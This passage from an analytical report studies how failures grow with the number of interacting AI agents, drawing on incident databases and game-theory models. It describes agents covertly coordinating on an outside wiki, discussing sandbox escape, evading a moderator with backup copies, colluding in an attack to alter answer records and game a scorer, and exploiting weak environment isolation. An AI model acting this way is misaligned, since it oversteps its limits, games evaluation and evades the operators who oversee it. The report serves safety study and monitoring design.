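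An agent that almost never starts a harmful plan may therefore often continue one. If each affected agent hands its work to three others and 40% of them continue it, R is 1.2. If it hands the work to only one other, R is below 1 even if 95% continue it. These rates are probably higher than they would be for messages on a board, because the experiment presented the unsafe work as the agent's own unfinished task and told it to continue. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would keep spreading from agent to agent.

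### Cases that cannot be compared

OpenAI's agents had already used an outside website as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site, over about two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages in six weeks, posted under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves.

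That is about 5 messages per name, compared with 58 messages and files per agent on the board in July. These two cases can't show how the number of messages changes with the number of participants, because one lasted weeks and the other days, the agents had different tasks, and the 3,700 names may not be 3,700 agents. A line through the two cases would have an exponent of −1.2, which would imply that more participants send fewer messages in total.

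Edits to the wiki also surged. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and none on 22 June. Agents may have attracted other agents, or OpenAI may have started more runs that week. We could only distinguish between these explanations if we knew the number of runs each day.

In a third case, according to OpenAI, heavy use by agents on 4 July made a shared internal service unavailable. The service later hosted the July board. This real overload resembles those in Johnson's resource-competition game, but finding a critical number of agents would require knowing the service's capacity and the rate at which each agent used it. Moltbook has a far larger population, but an account may be inactive and most posts get no reply, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of interactions.

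### Why incident databases give no exponent

Databases that collect many incidents might seem to solve the problem of single cases. However, the number of failures in a database is a product of three things:

reported failures = agents × failures per agent × share of failures reported.

Measuring how failures per agent change with the number of agents requires knowing how many agents there are and keeping the share of failures that get reported constant. Neither is currently possible.

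*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and notes that data on deployment and use are missing or private for most types of AI harm. Self-driving cars are an exception, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) can divide their incidents by the number of autonomous miles driven in California. Even with good exposure data, rare failures take a long time to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) estimates that showing a difference in severe accidents would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a mile might be a completed task or an exchange with another agent, but no public register counts either.

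The way a database counts incidents can also hide the effect of the number of agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents. It counts a campaign as one record however many agents or victims are involved, so an attack by 684 agents counts the same as an attack by one. If agents increasingly fail in large groups, the number of records could stay level while the number of agents involved multiplies.

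Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates. The share of records that involve actual harm, for example, depends heavily on a few researchers who publish many demonstrations. It was 24% among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 40% after Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records.

The failure rate per agent also changes as companies replace their models. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents in a safe environment and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the hazard blamed in the incident report, the rate was at most 1%.

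That range is wide enough to distort any estimate of the exponent. Suppose failures grow linearly with the number of agents, and the number of agents doubles while users switch from a model that fails 18% of the time to one that fails 33% of the time. Failures rise by a factor of 3.7, which gives an apparent exponent of 1.9 instead of 1. If users switch in the other direction, failures rise by only 9%, and the apparent exponent is 0.13.

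The reported share is just as unstable. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan notes that no US law required disclosure. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours an independent researcher was finding other sites that the same kind of agents had used. The number of known cases therefore depended on who was looking. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

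Bigger incidents are probably also more likely to make the news. If journalists hear about 1% of failures in populations of 1,000 agents and 3% in populations of 10,000, the number of reported failures rises 30-fold when the real number rises tenfold. An exponent estimated from the reports would then be about 1.5, even though the real growth is linear.

Incident records also contain duplicates and errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an automated incident monitor with at least three entries about the wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*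 page lists one incident, dated 24 May 2026. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and the sources contradicted 2 more.

Later investigation can't always fill the gaps, because many developers delete their agents' logs quickly or never keep them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Replicating incidents is more promising, because researchers know exactly how many runs they made and can repeat them with the same model. Running one replicated incident with 10, 100 and 1,000 connected agents would directly measure the exponent relating failures to the number of agents.

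### How far the models' assumptions hold

The July records can't supply an exponent, but they do allow a check on the assumptions behind the game theory and the simulations.

Many results about large populations assume that agents are anonymous. Agents on the July board named themselves, often after their tasks, and sent requests to particular agents. The names let agents remember who had offered or promised what, so strategies based on reputation could work better than they do in models of anonymous play. But nothing tied a name to an agent, so a cheat could return under a new name. Agents on the wiki even discussed impersonating its moderators. Agents with verified identities would be much more like the members of the maple syrup cartel, which can monitor each member's sales.

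Most of the games also offer two choices, cooperate or defect, whereas Graber describes three roles in the July incident. About a dozen agents made discoveries, about a hundred reproduced them and made them easier to use, and roughly 700 applied the results. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and 28 of the 684 attackers stopped attacking while still running. One more discoverer could do far more damage than a hundred more agents applying the results, so total loss need not grow in proportion to the number of participants.

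Every agent could read the whole board, which suits a mean-field model, but assignments were concentrated, so random mixing poorly describes who directed whom. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. In cascade models, such hubs raise R well above the value calculated from the average number of contacts.

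The hubs may also have been a weakness. The eleven agents METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then dropped sharply. But 246 runs, a fifth of those on the board, ended within the same 15 minutes that night for reasons METR could not establish, so the drop could reflect the loss of the coordinators, the other agents or both.

Payoffs in the games are usually fixed and known. In this case, the payoffs changed with each discovery, and the agents misjudged them. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. A model with the true payoffs would have predicted no attack at any population size.

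Simulations often use identical agents, and the July population was close to identical. Greenblatt (2026), which summarizes METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* under the same title, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal model. Yet for 32 hours only about a fifth of the agents on the board took part, and late on 11 July, 48 of the 565 then present were still not attacking. The agents had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages. Copies of a model can therefore behave differently for a long time, then almost all do the same thing after one public event. A simulation with a constant correlation between agents would miss that change.

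Finally, hardly any of the models include an operator who can switch agents off. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by who governs them. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules, and in the third, agents interact on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. The July incident belongs to the first tier, where stopping a failure should be easiest.

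An operator can only stop failures it has noticed, though. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the service that failed on 4 July, and the rebuild happened to erase an earlier message board. Agents set up a new one the same day, but no alert led OpenAI to investigate until 19 July. During those eleven days, failures could grow much as they do in models without an operator. On the wiki, which OpenAI did not own, a moderator deleted pages but could not stop the agents, which made backup copies. The edits stopped only when OpenAI apparently shut the agents down.

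### Rules that change the effect of size

Keeping groups of agents separate is the most direct way to stop group size from growing with the population. If tens of thousands of agents each work alone, failures grow in proportion to the number of agents, except for failures that share a cause. Wu and colleagues checked whether public systems for testing agents keep them apart. With one system's default settings, information passed between two supposedly separate environments. The same kind of transfer failed in another system, which gives each environment its own network. An operator can therefore have one large group without knowing it, and a setting chosen in advance can prevent that however many agents there are.

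Graber's formula suggests a second remedy, which is to keep the record of how agents got their answers where the agents cannot alter it. Then ψ and a are both 0, and the threshold is 100% for a board of any size. Graber concedes that this is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only reason to attack in the model. Real agents may have other reasons, but the remedy removes this one, and the operator doesn't need to know how many agents there are or what they believe.

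Making detection more likely also raises the threshold, but the effect weakens as the board grows. In the earlier example, a perceived risk of 1 keeps the threshold at 33% when the board peaks at 100 agents, but at 1,000 agents the risk to each attacker has to be 5.5. If the monitoring needed per agent is proportional to that risk, total monitoring has to grow faster than the number of agents. The random audits in the public-goods game only had to grow as fast as membership.

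Other safeguards make individual agents more reliable. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, there was no attacker. The agent had overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Warnings that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, and agents caused no harm when a user had to confirm their actions. Such measures lower the failure rate at every population size, which can prevent a great deal of harm without changing the exponent.

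People's time also limits user confirmation. If one person can properly check 200 actions a day and each agent needs ten checks a day, that person can supervise 20 agents. With 40 agents, either half of the actions wait or the checks become careless. This limit disappears if the number of people checking rises with the number of agents, as it does when each user supervises only a few.

Graber summarises another market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which the system suppressed collusion by enforcing publicly stated rules while agents were running, whereas prohibitions in the agents' prompts did not suppress it. This is good evidence that an institution can reduce a failure. To show that it also changes how the failure varies with the number of agents, researchers would need to run the same market with, say, 4 and 64 sellers, each with and without enforcement.

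Experiments on sanctions and reputation leave a similar gap. The language models that could choose a group with rewards and punishments always played seven at a time. Wu and Xiao came closest to testing an institution at different population sizes. They found that a public record kept agents informed in populations where gossip no longer reached them, but they made this comparison using agents with fixed rules and tested only gossip with language models.

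The agents on the July board developed some rules of their own, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared work. For a while, the others obeyed one coordinator's request to wait. At other times the rules failed, and one agent complained that another was blocking its queue and had ignored requests to pause. Nobody on the board could enforce a request, so the agents sometimes got in one another's way. Effective sanctions would have reduced those clashes and probably made the attack on Hugging Face more efficient.
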